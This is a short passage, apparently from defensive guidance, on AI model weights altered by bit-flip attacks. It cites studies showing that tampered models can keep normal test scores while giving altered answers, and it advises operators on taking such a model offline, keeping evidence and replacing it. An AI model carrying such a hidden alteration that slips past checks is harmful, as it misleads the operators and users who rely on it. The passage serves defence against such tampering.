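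Suspected tampering is the strongest reason to withdraw a model. Karamat and colleagues chose which bits to flip using an attack method designed to ruin a model, and an operator would notice that damage immediately. But an attacker who wants to change particular answers has good reason to leave the others unchanged. The altered models in Guo and colleagues' study kept respectable scores on general tests, so such a model could pass every check described here. The attacker may also have made more than one change, in which case repairing an obvious fault would give the operator false confidence while a subtler one remained.

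If an attacker altered the weights, the operator should take the model offline and keep the altered weights and the machine's logs as evidence. The operator also needs to find out how the attacker got in, because anyone who still has access can change the weights again. The replacement should come from a source the attacker could not have reached. If no such source exists for this model, a different model from a trusted source is safer than a repaired one.
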